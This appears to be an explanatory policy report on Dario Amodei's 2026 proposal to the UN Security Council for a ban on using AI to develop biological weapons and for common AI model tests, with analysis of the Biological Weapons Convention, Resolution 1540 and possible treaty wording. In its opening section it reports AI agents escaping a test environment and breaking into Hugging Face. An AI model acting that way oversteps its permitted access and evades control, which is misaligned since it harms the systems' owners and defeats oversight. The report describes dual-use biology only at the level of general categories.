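# An international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and shared safety tests for AI models

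## The proposed ban and the treaty that already exists

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms or toxins prepared or used to harm people, animals or crops. Nearly all governments have renounced them under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its drafters wrote it before genetic engineering became an industry and had no reason to consider artificial intelligence (AI). AI models can now answer advanced biology questions and help scientists design proteins, so governments and companies are asking whether the treaty covers such help and whether anyone would notice if a weapons-maker received it.

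In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed to the United Nations Security Council that states agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, and agree on common tests for advanced AI models. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models.

### What Amodei asked of the Security Council

The Council met on 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. France, which held the rotating presidency, called the meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told reporters that the meeting was prompted by a series of incidents over the summer in which AI models got out of control and entered technology companies' systems, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). In the best-known case, in July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision)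 belonging to the US company OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes AI models.

The meeting therefore focused mainly on loss of control. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* said the objective was to show the practical risks of AI losing control in ways that affect international security. Barrot's agenda also included malicious use of AI by non-state actors, and one of the meeting's four guiding questions was how to evaluate and verify AI models as fast as companies develop them. Biological weapons fell under those two topics.

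The Council had discussed AI before. Britain convened the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. South Korea held an open debate in September 2025. The 2026 meeting was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, as cited in Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026).

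Amodei spoke third, by video. He named two risks that he thought grave enough for the Council: misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and models whose abilities outrun their developers' control over them. The fullest account of his requests is Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), which lists three areas for cooperation:

- narrow agreements that every country can support, with a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons as the example;
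- evaluation and verification systems with which states can assess the abilities of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and check that others keep their commitments;
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a system for notifying other states of AI incidents that matter to global security.

Amodei offered the ban as an example of a narrow agreement, with no draft text, and reporters have worded it differently. Xinhua describes a prohibition on using AI to "develop" biological weapons, while dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) uses "make". The Indian Express, describing an essay that Amodei published earlier in the month, refers to a ban on AI "assistance" for biological weapons. The wording would matter in a treaty because a rule against developing weapons with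 AI applies to the person developing the weapon, while a rule against assistance could also reach the company whose model gave the help.

The request for tests is older than the request for a ban. At the Council's first AI meeting, in 2023, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark urged governments to work on ways to test AI systems for "capabilities, misuses and potential safety flaws" (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). According to the United Nations summary of his remarks, he warned that a system that improves the understanding of biology can also help to build biological weapons, and argued that robust evaluations would let governments hold companies to account. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has since become co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, raised malicious use in bioweapons again at the 2025 debate (United Nations, *‘Innovation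 Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*).

Others at the 2026 meeting backed parts of the programme. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and for a rapid incident-reporting system. Britain and France supported international rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), but the United States did not. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wanted bodies like the Council to share best practices and not to set up "a global regulatory scheme", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The meeting produced no international agreement, RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported, and discussion of AI moved the next day to a summit between Presidents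 Trump and Xi in Washington.

The American refusal may not rule out a ban on biological weapons, however. In September 2025 Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would use AI to help uphold the existing ban. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the announcement as a way to strengthen the BWC. If sponsors presented a new agreement as arms control and kept it separate from general AI regulation, it would at least start from a goal Washington has endorsed.

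### A near-term ban and a distant speed limit

The speech drew on a plan that Amodei had published eleven days earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. First, AI does a growing part of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he fears that it could outrun people's ability to understand the results. Second, the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. By "pacing" he means that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and have outside evaluators confirm it, not that they should stop training.

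The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside assessors lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
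3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The ban is one of the more modest measures in the third step. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would begin with narrow agreements to ban AI assistance for biological weapons and to require testing of powerful models before release for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks. (Alignment is whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.) More ambitious measures might follow, including a mutually agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He considers a full global pause unlikely because other countries would find it extremely difficult to verify.

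The ban could come sooner than a speed limit mostly because it would require less of governments and companies. A government that promises not to use AI for biological weapons has almost certainly renounced such use already, and its AI companies can carry on as before. A speed limit would restrain the competition between them. Amodei does not think that US companies should slow down alone while Chinese ones are free to advance, and he supports continued restrictions on the export of advanced chips to China. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave both sides more room to negotiate limits later, which puts the speed limit some years away.

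Amodei doubts a global pause because it would be hard to verify. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is easier to sign than a limit on the pace of AI development, but it may well be harder to verify. Training a frontier model takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Work on a biological weapon can go on in an ordinary laboratory, and a conversation with a chatbot leaves no trace that a foreign government could see.

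### What the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids

In Article I, the Convention's central provision, each party promises never, in any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

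Article I bans biological agents and toxins according to their purpose instead of listing forbidden organisms, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The type and quantity of an agent count as evidence of its purpose. Botulinum toxin, for example, is among the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject minute doses of it to treat muscle spasms, so a hospital's supply is lawful. A government that accumulated the toxin in bulk, with no medical or protective programme to account for it, would be in breach.

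The Convention already covers biological weapons developed with AI. Article I applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a state that used an AI model to design a toxin for hostile ends would break the Convention just as if its scientists had designed it without one. At their review conferences, held roughly every five years, the parties have affirmed in general terms that Article I covers later developments in science and technology. But the ban depends on purpose, and much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, tools and materials serve peaceful and hostile ends. Whoever enforces the ban therefore has to find out what people intend.

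Under Article III, parties promise not to transfer the forbidden items "to any recipient whatsoever", which plainly includes terrorist groups. Their promise not to assist, encourage or induce others to make or acquire such items is narrower, and names only states, groups of states and international organisations. Advice from an AI model is more like assistance than the transfer of an agent, so the narrower wording is the relevant one. Review conferences have read the article as also covering recipients below the level of the state, but this is a political understanding among the parties and did not change the text. On either reading, Article III binds governments and places no direct duty on companies.

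The treaty reaches companies and individuals through Article IV, which requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the acts named in Article I on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Each party chooses its measures in accordance with its own constitution, so national laws differ. The main US statute, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, became law in May 1990. It makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly assist a foreign state or an organisation in doing so. The "knowingly" requirement would cover an engineer who deliberately helped a weapons programme, but it is hard to apply to an AI company whose model answered a question that nobody at the company read.

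A party that suspects another of a breach can turn to Articles V and VI. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, and under a procedure they have since agreed, any party can call a formal consultative meeting. Cuba did so in 1997 and Russia in 2022, both with accusations against the United States. Under Article VI, a party that finds a breach may lodge a complaint with the Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council begins. Russia lodged such a complaint later in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for its draft resolution to open an investigation, three members voted against, and ten abstained.

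That episode is weak evidence of how well Article VI would work in a well-founded case, since most members evidently did not find the complaint persuasive. But the structure is still a problem, because each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself or an ally, and the Convention has no inspectorate to establish the facts beforehand. Negotiations on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001. BWC members already take their most serious disputes to the Security Council, which Amodei addressed in September.

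Close to 190 states are parties to the Convention, nearly as many as belong to the UN, so membership is not its weak point. Israel is the most prominent of the few states that have not joined.

### Resolution 1540 and non-state actors

The BWC is a treaty among governments, which made it poorly suited to stopping terrorists. In April 2004 the UN Security Council tried to address this with Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Chapter VII allows the Council to impose binding obligations, so the resolution applies to every UN member, including those that never joined the BWC.

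The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. It bars states from supporting attempts to obtain such weapons by non-state actors, which it defines as individuals or entities acting without the lawful authority of any state. States must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons. Those laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and people who assist or finance the effort. States must also keep domestic controls, such as physical protection and export controls, over related materials, which the resolution defines to include equipment and technology.

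This covers much of what Amodei described. Every state already has a duty to outlaw a person's work on a biological weapon, including work done with a chatbot, and to outlaw knowingly helping with it. A committee of the Council collects national reports on how states carry out the resolution, but it does not inspect laboratories and cannot punish a state whose laws fall short. The resolution also lets each government decide which controls on technology are "appropriate" and "effective", and it was written in 2004 without AI models in mind.

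Resolution 1540 is also a precedent for the Security Council creating a general rule for all states without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. Such a resolution needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from a permanent member. A ban on using AI for biological weapons could take that form. A separate treaty, or an understanding adopted at a BWC review conference, would be slower or weaker, but more governments could help write it.

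### What AI could contribute to a weapons effort

AI can help someone trying to make a biological weapon in three broad ways. With any of them, making a weapon still takes people, materials and a laboratory, and experiments would have to show how much each one helps in practice.

The most familiar kind of AI help is advice. A general-purpose chatbot, such as Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is trained on enormous amounts of text and can explain scientific literature, suggest a plan or help a user understand why something went wrong. Much of this help is also available from books and colleagues, but the concern is that a patient and knowledgeable assistant may supply expertise that a small group lacks. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do with AI help than with the resources they would otherwise have. In one sign of interest in such help, Anthropic said in September 2026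 that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. This leaves open what the scientists intended, which is often hard to determine in dual-use research.

Biological design tools are specialised AI models that learn from biological data, such as protein structures and genetic sequences, instead of ordinary text. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Other tools propose new proteins or stretches of genome with properties that the user specifies. Scientists use these tools to develop medicines and vaccines, but a hostile user might try to design agents with properties not found in nature. Someone would still have to make any proposed agent and test whether it works.

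AI can also automate laboratory work. Software already directs robots that handle liquids and take measurements, and some commercial laboratories run experiments that customers order remotely. An AI agent that could plan an experiment, send it to such a laboratory and revise the plan based on the results would take over some of the practical work that has traditionally required trained people, and it could do so around the clock.

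Chatbots and design tools may change the threat in different ways. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that language models could give more people access to existing abilities, while biological design tools could increase the worst harm that skilled people can do. The two also need different controls. A few companies run the leading chatbots on their own computers, so they can refuse requests and review or close accounts. But many design tools come from university groups that publish them for anyone to download, and the developers then cannot see who uses them or for what.

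The line between general models and specialised biological software is becoming less clear as general models take on biological research and learn to operate that software. On the day of the Council meeting, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with possible uses in gene editing. Amodei called the finding preliminary. Even so, such work goes beyond answering questions, and a ban written only for chatbots would soon be out of date.

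### What a new ban would add, and why tests come with it

The BWC and Resolution 1540 may leave little for a new ban to do. A government that used AI to build a biological weapon would already be violating Article I of the BWC, and Resolution 1540 already requires governments to outlaw the same act by terrorists. A new agreement that repeated these prohibitions with a mention of AI would only reaffirm them, and it might wrongly suggest that the general purpose criterion had not covered AI before.

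A more substantial agreement would have to address something the existing rules leave vague, most likely the duties of AI developers. A developer with no hostile purpose may know nothing about a particular user, but its model could still help that user develop a biological weapon. Neither the Convention nor the resolution specifies what the company must do to prevent misuse, or what governments must require of it. An agreement could specify both. It could also give states a way to check one another's compliance, which the Convention has never had, but governments have failed to agree on this for decades, and AI does not obviously make agreement easier.

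Shared tests address a problem with banning things by purpose, which is that an inspector cannot find a purpose by examining a model. The purposes belong to the people who use it, and a model that can help a vaccine researcher may also be able to help someone making a weapon. Evaluators can measure, before release, how much help a model can give and how reliably its safeguards withhold that help from the wrong people. Governments that used the same tests could at least agree on which models call for precautions. Common tests would also address loss of control, the concern that brought the Council together, which a ban on biological weapons would not cover. But a government whose models score low on a biology test could still have a weapons programme, and a high score is not in itself a violation. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes Amodei's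 call for "common global standards for testing AI models". How far results under such standards could serve as evidence that a state or a company has kept its word is a separate question, and his proposal depends on it.

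## Defining what would be forbidden

Amodei left it to others to define what a ban would forbid. A ban could forbid AI work done for a hostile purpose, certain kinds of AI work whatever their purpose, or the release of AI models with certain abilities unless precautions are in place. The three model clauses below are illustrations written for this report, and no government has proposed them.

### Four cases for a drafter

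Any sensible wording would stop a terrorist group from planning an attack with an AI model. The difficulty lies with legitimate work that resembles weapons work, and with developers who never touch a pathogen. Four cases cover most of that ground:

- *A vaccine laboratory* uses AI to predict immune escape, meaning the mutations that would let a virus get past the immunity people have from vaccines or earlier infections. The laboratory wants to update its vaccine in time, but its predictions also describe a virus that would defeat the current one.
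- *A state biodefence programme* uses AI to work out what an enemy might build, and perhaps makes small amounts of it to test detectors and treatments.
- *Researchers design bacteriophages with AI.* Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.
- *A company releases an open-weight biological design tool.* It publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computers and alter it.

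The phage case has already happened, as King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, published in *Science* on 6 August 2026. They had posted an early version in September 2025, before peer review, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. The team, from Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute, used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns from DNA much as a chatbot learns them from text. The researchers took a small, harmless and well-studied phage as their template and had the models write thousands of variations on its 11-gene genome. They picked 302 designs for the laboratory and built 285, of which 16, or about one in eighteen, gave working phages.

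Designs that stayed closer to natural genomes worked more often. Each of the 16 that worked still had 67 to 392 mutations not found in its nearest natural relative, according to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), and the most distant would count as a new species under some definitions. A mixture containing the 16 overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the template phage, while a mixture of natural phages could not. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that none of this shows that AI can design a pandemic virus.

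### A ban by purpose

> *Illustrative clause:* No party shall use an AI system, or knowingly help others to use one, to develop, produce or acquire biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

This wording applies the general purpose criterion to AI. Governments have already accepted that principle, and it does not go out of date as software changes, because it depends on the scientist's purpose. Legitimate research, including that of the vaccine laboratory and the phage researchers, could continue without anyone's permission.

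A biodefence programme is lawful if its purpose is protective, but usually only the government running it can know whether it is. Governments argued about this long before AI. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that US agencies had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and planned to make a modified strain of anthrax, to prepare defences. American officials considered the work defensive and lawful, but some arms-control specialists thought it breached the Biological Weapons Convention or came close to doing so. AI widens the overlap between defensive and offensive work. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025) observes that the tools needed to defend against an AI-designed pathogen are the same tools that could create it.

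The clause does not cover the company with the open-weight design tool, because the company has no hostile purpose. This holds even if a stranger later uses the tool in a weapons project, because the clause includes the word "knowingly" and the company does not know who downloads its model.

Purpose is also harder to prove when the work is digital. The size of a toxin stockpile can reveal its owner's purpose, but the size of a collection of AI-generated designs doesn't show whether its owner wants a vaccine or a weapon. Some of the research that Anthropic reported blocking in September 2026 concerned avian flu variants that might pass more easily to mammals. Anthropic said that such research can serve medical prevention or military ends, according to Fakti.bg's *The New Danger*.

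### A ban by activity

A clause could read, "No party shall use an AI system, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to use one, to design or modify an agent on the annexed list, or to give any agent a function on that list."

With a list, officials can check a project without guessing at motives, and AI companies can check users' requests the same way. The list could name organisms, functions or both. For functions, a drafter might start from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, whose signatories include scientists from the United States, China, Nigeria and India. They worry about AI that helps make pathogens more virulent, more transmissible or resistant to medical treatment. They also mention agents that could evade disease surveillance or the screening of DNA orders.

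Immune escape would be near the top of any such list, so the clause would forbid the vaccine laboratory's work and much of the biodefence programme's. A drafter could exempt protective research, but somebody would then have to decide which research is protective, and that again requires judging its purpose.

A ban based on a list of organisms would not cover the phages, partly because they infect only bacteria and partly because nobody could have listed them before they existed. A dangerous new virus could not be listed in advance either. A carelessly worded list of functions might forbid the phages, because they overcame the resistance of their bacterial hosts and an annex might include a phrase like "overcoming host resistance". The drafter would have to limit the functions to agents that harm people, animals or plants.

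The company would again not be in violation, because its users would be the ones designing biological agents. The clause could be enforced against those users only if their own governments found out.

Lists also become outdated. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with lists of toxic chemicals attached, and its parties first changed those lists in 2019, the year after a Novichok nerve agent poisoned people in England. An annex on AI and biology would have to change far more often. A very precise list of functions could also do harm by showing hostile readers which changes experts fear most.

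### A ban by capability

> *Illustrative clause:* Each party shall ensure that no one under its jurisdiction releases an AI model that performs above the agreed level on the agreed biological tests, unless the agreed safeguards are in place.

This clause requires AI developers to have safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account checks, that keep a model from being misused. The duty applies once the model reaches a threshold, which is a set level of ability in tests. Developers can comply without knowing their users' motives, and a government can check compliance before a model is released instead of waiting for an attack.

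The approach has some support among experts from rival countries. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of an unofficial dialogue that included American, Chinese and Russian participants. It calls for safety tests before release and thresholds based on capabilities. Its endorsers include Tianjin University's biosafety research centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. However, participants spoke for themselves, and no government has made any commitment.

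The clause uses the word "agreed" three times because it leaves the difficult decisions to an annex. One level on one test would not be enough, because chatbots and design tools raise different risks. A test of how well a chatbot coaches a novice would reveal little about a tool for designing genomes. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) sees this difference in risks as a complication for the uniform rules that governments have usually applied to weapons of mass destruction. In testimony to the US Congress, Pannu (2025) proposed giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests advanced AI models, authority to define the "narrow subset" of biological models that pose risks to society. An international agreement would need someone to do this for all its parties.

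The phage work shows that the exact wording of a test can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Evo can help write a working viral genome, though only for harmless phages, so it would cross a threshold that covered all viruses. If the test covered only viruses that infect people, Evo 2 as released would probably not cross it. Its developers left viruses of eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) out of its training data, and King and colleagues report that this omission prevents the original model from designing such viruses.

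An evaluator could also test the wrong version of a model. The original Evo models failed to reproduce the template phage, and the team got usable designs only after training them further on related phages. Testing only the models as first released would have missed this ability. The phages posed no danger, but the same gap in testing could matter with a different model and user.

Of the four cases, this clause affects the open-weight release most. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, the company can no longer refuse requests, close accounts or take the model back. For models above the threshold, the clause therefore comes close to banning open release, unless the safeguard is that the developers left certain data out of training. The INHR/CNAS group suggests that governments consider limiting open access to the weights of certain models trained on large volumes of sensitive biological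 data. Such a rule would be based on a model's training data, which may be easier to establish than its abilities.

The vaccine laboratory could keep working, though its AI provider might refuse some requests until it had confirmed who was asking. The biodefence programme might avoid the clause by using a model that its government never releases. Replacing "releases" with "develops or operates" would bring that model under the clause, but few governments would let outsiders test a classified model.

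Oddly, the clause also does not restrict the people who make the weapons, so someone who built a biological weapon with the help of an old or mediocre model would not have broken it.

| Case | Ban by purpose | Ban by activity | Ban by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine laboratory | Allowed | Forbidden without an exemption | Allowed, with some requests delayed or refused |
| Biodefence programme | Allowed if the stated purpose is true | Forbidden without an exemption | Allowed, and a secret model escapes testing |
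| AI-designed phages | Allowed | Allowed if the list is well worded | Depends on which viruses the test covers |
| Open-weight design tool | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden above the threshold unless safeguards survive release |

A drafter can combine these approaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical can qualify, whether or not it is listed. Its lists determine which chemicals governments and companies must declare and open to inspection, and most listed chemicals are still lawful in industry and medicine. An AI agreement could similarly define the forbidden act by purpose, use a list of functions to identify requests that developers should examine more closely, and use tested ability to decide which developers have duties. The vaccine laboratory would then have to identify itself but could continue its work.

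### Lewis's case against a new agreement

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), doubts that governments should be drafting such a text now. In an article that CEPA published on 31 August 2026, he responded to the calls for an international agreement that followed the phage paper. He sees two forms that an agreement could take.

One is a political pledge, in which the leaders of the major powers promise not to engage in research that uses AI to develop advanced biological weapons. It would need no tests or annexes. It would need the personal backing of the American, Russian and Chinese presidents, which Lewis considers unlikely at present. (The word "advanced" would also be a mistake in a final text, since the Biological Weapons Convention bans crude weapons as well.)

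The other form is a set of performance thresholds. Lewis compares them with the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries that restricts missiles according to range and payload. He argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. He therefore considers calls for an international agreement premature and thinks governments would do better to amend existing non-proliferation agreements. He writes that AI is not a weapon and that the world may never need an agreement specifically about it. He also does not think AI changes the main obstacles to using biological weapons, which are that they are unpredictable, hard to deploy and liable to infect the attacker. The risk of infecting the attacker is a bigger obstacle for armies than for terrorists who do not care whom they infect.

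The phage work supports him on thresholds. The missile regime's best-known thresholds, a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres, date from 1987 and are still in use. AI models are less stable, since further training or better tools can change what people do with a model after its developer has tested it.

The missile regime also suggests a reply to Lewis, however. Its founders were mainly concerned with nuclear warheads, and their figures were poorly suited to lighter chemical and biological payloads. In 1993 the members addressed this by adding a strong presumption against exporting any missile they judged was intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction, whatever its range. Lewis's objection counts against writing a fixed score into a treaty, but much less against a treaty that requires testing and lets a technical body revise the scores.

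### The case for a new text

The best argument for a new text concerns people with no hostile purpose, such as the company that publishes its design tool. Article IV of the Convention lets each government choose its own measures, so one country could require developers to test their models while another did not. People in the first country could then download an untested model the same day a developer in the second published it. A shared minimum duty would address that. The INHR/CNAS group similarly recommends that governments consider mandates where competition keeps companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. Governments that want their own AI industries to win face a similar temptation not to require tests.

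A new text could also settle how the old ones apply to digital work. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, brought experts from 32 countries to Trieste to simulate a scientific advisory meeting for the Convention. Its report, *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), notes that AI tools produce digital outputs rather than physical ones. Article I is about agents and toxins, but it forbids parties to "develop" banned agents as well as to possess them. Design is an early part of development, so the more persuasive reading is that the article covers designing a weapon on a computer. But rival governments might reject that reading when the design files are their own. A government that had designed a weapon and made nothing could claim that it possessed no agent.

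A useful agreement would also have to define who counts as a developer. A duty on "companies" would have missed the phage team, whose members work at a university and a non-profit institute. It might also have missed their work, which was further training of existing models. The agreement would have to say when a group that alters someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. Existing law on biological weapons offers little help with this, and the Trieste experts noted that even "AI" has no official definition.

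The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that governments will need to strengthen existing international frameworks and create new ones, for both states and non-state actors. After the phage paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote in *Science* that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not" (quoted in Common Dreams).

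Lewis could answer that national laws would be enough. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, whose domestic rules could cover them without a treaty. This is a good argument for chatbots but a weaker one for biological design tools, since universities in many countries can build and publish them.

Lewis's proposal to amend the Convention would also be difficult to carry out. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of parties have accepted it, and then only for those that have. Amending the Convention is therefore much like negotiating a new treaty with close to 190 governments, and Lewis argues that every additional participant makes agreement harder.

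### Extending the Biological Weapons Convention

Some proposals would keep the Convention and broaden the meaning of its terms. In the most detailed, written for a 2025 NTI-sponsored competition, Borkar and colleagues want the parties to affirm two broader definitions at a review conference or special meeting. Biological agents would include those that harm "inanimate entities", such as microbes that corrode pipelines or break down concrete. Biological weapons would include "digital systems, computer code" designed to enable the production or use of agents for hostile purposes. The proposal's main example is an attacker who hacks a DNA synthesis company and alters an order so that the machine makes DNA that encodes a toxin.

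The second change would bring very few AI models under the treaty, because the code must be *designed* for hostile use. A model trained specially for weapons work would qualify, but a general chatbot or an ordinary design tool would not. The wording would usefully establish that software can be part of a biological weapon, but it would not change the legal position of the company with the open-weight tool. The first change also has a drawback, because it would give environmental biotechnology the same dual-use problem that medicine already has. Borkar and colleagues, for example, describe a student team that engineered bacteria to recover copper from electronic waste and recognised that such bacteria might also damage working electronics.

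The parties also have to divide their attention between AI and other subjects. Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2026) that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel.

A review conference could do a good deal without changing any definition. At the 1996 conference, the parties agreed that Article I covers applications of genome studies, a field that barely existed when diplomats wrote the treaty. They also dealt with a more serious gap, which was that Article I does not mention the *use* of biological weapons. Iran proposed an amendment to add it. Instead of adopting the amendment, the parties declared that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes is effectively a violation of Article I, and that understanding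 has held since. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of later agreements among a treaty's parties about what it means, so such a declaration can carry legal weight.

The parties could likewise declare that using AI to design a biological agent for hostile purposes counts as developing it, even if nobody has made the agent yet. They could add that the duty not to assist a weapons programme covers help from an AI model that a government controls. Those two statements would achieve nearly everything a ban by purpose could, and no parliament would have to ratify them.

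A review conference could recommend that the "necessary measures" under Article IV include requiring developers to test capable models and add safeguards, and could invite governments to report on what they have done. It could not impose penalties, set up inspections or bind a country outside the treaty. Governments would need a separate agreement or a Security Council resolution to ban models based on their capabilities.

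The next opportunity is the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. The BWC Working Group has been preparing measures to strengthen the Convention since 2023. The previous review conference urged it to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", according to the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group missed that date and had only five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

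Delegations made progress in August on a standing mechanism to review scientific and technological developments. It could give the parties regular advice on AI, which the INHR/CNAS group has requested. Delegations remained divided over transfer controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to restrict transfers that could help a weapons programme. A rule about withholding biological design tools would fall within that dispute.

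All of this depends on consensus, so a single government can block an understanding. In 2022 the parties could not agree on the usual declaration interpreting the treaty article by article. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which resumed in Geneva in November 2026, also require consensus. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), governments reached consensus on banning blinding lasers in 1995, but supporters of a landmine ban grew tired of waiting and took their negotiations outside the UN process. The United States never ratified the resulting treaty. A similar move for AI might leave out the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

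The laser ban is the more encouraging precedent for a narrow agreement on a dual-use technology. *AI and Arms Control*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, counts it among arms control's successes. The paper considers an absolute ban on military AI probably infeasible but sees potential in prohibiting specific uses. The 1995 protocol forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and armies kept their laser range-finders. That wording works because an engineer can examine a laser weapon and judge what its makers built it to do. A drafter could use the same wording for an AI model trained for weapons work, but a weapons-maker who can download a general biological design tool has little reason to build such a model.

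## Checking whether governments comply

Whichever of the three wordings governments chose, each government would want to know whether the others were complying. Nuclear and chemical treaties have inspectors to check this. The BWC has none, and its parties have argued for more than thirty years about verification, or how to check one another's compliance. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would raise the same argument, because it would concern the same weapons.

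### Why biological programmes are hard to see

Biological weapons programmes are harder to inspect than nuclear or chemical ones. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants whose output inspectors can weigh. Chemical arsenals of military use run to hundreds or thousands of tonnes. A biological programme can operate in a few rooms of a larger institute. Because microbes multiply, a government that expects inspectors can destroy its stock, clean the equipment and start again later from a sample that fits in a freezer.

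Inspectors also learn little about what the owners intend from finding equipment in working order, because the same fermenters can make vaccines, antibiotics or a weapon. For this reason some specialists increasingly believe that true verification of the BWC may be impossible, according to Fluegel (2025) in the Carnegie Endowment commentary *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. Governments have reasons to keep inspectors out, because their laboratories hold commercial secrets and inspecting a biodefence programme would reveal which attacks the country cannot yet stop.

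### What exposed the Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositary governments, which keep the treaty's official records. It ratified the treaty in 1975 while building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

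In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow band downwind of the facility. The team counted at least 66 deaths, while New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the toll above 100.

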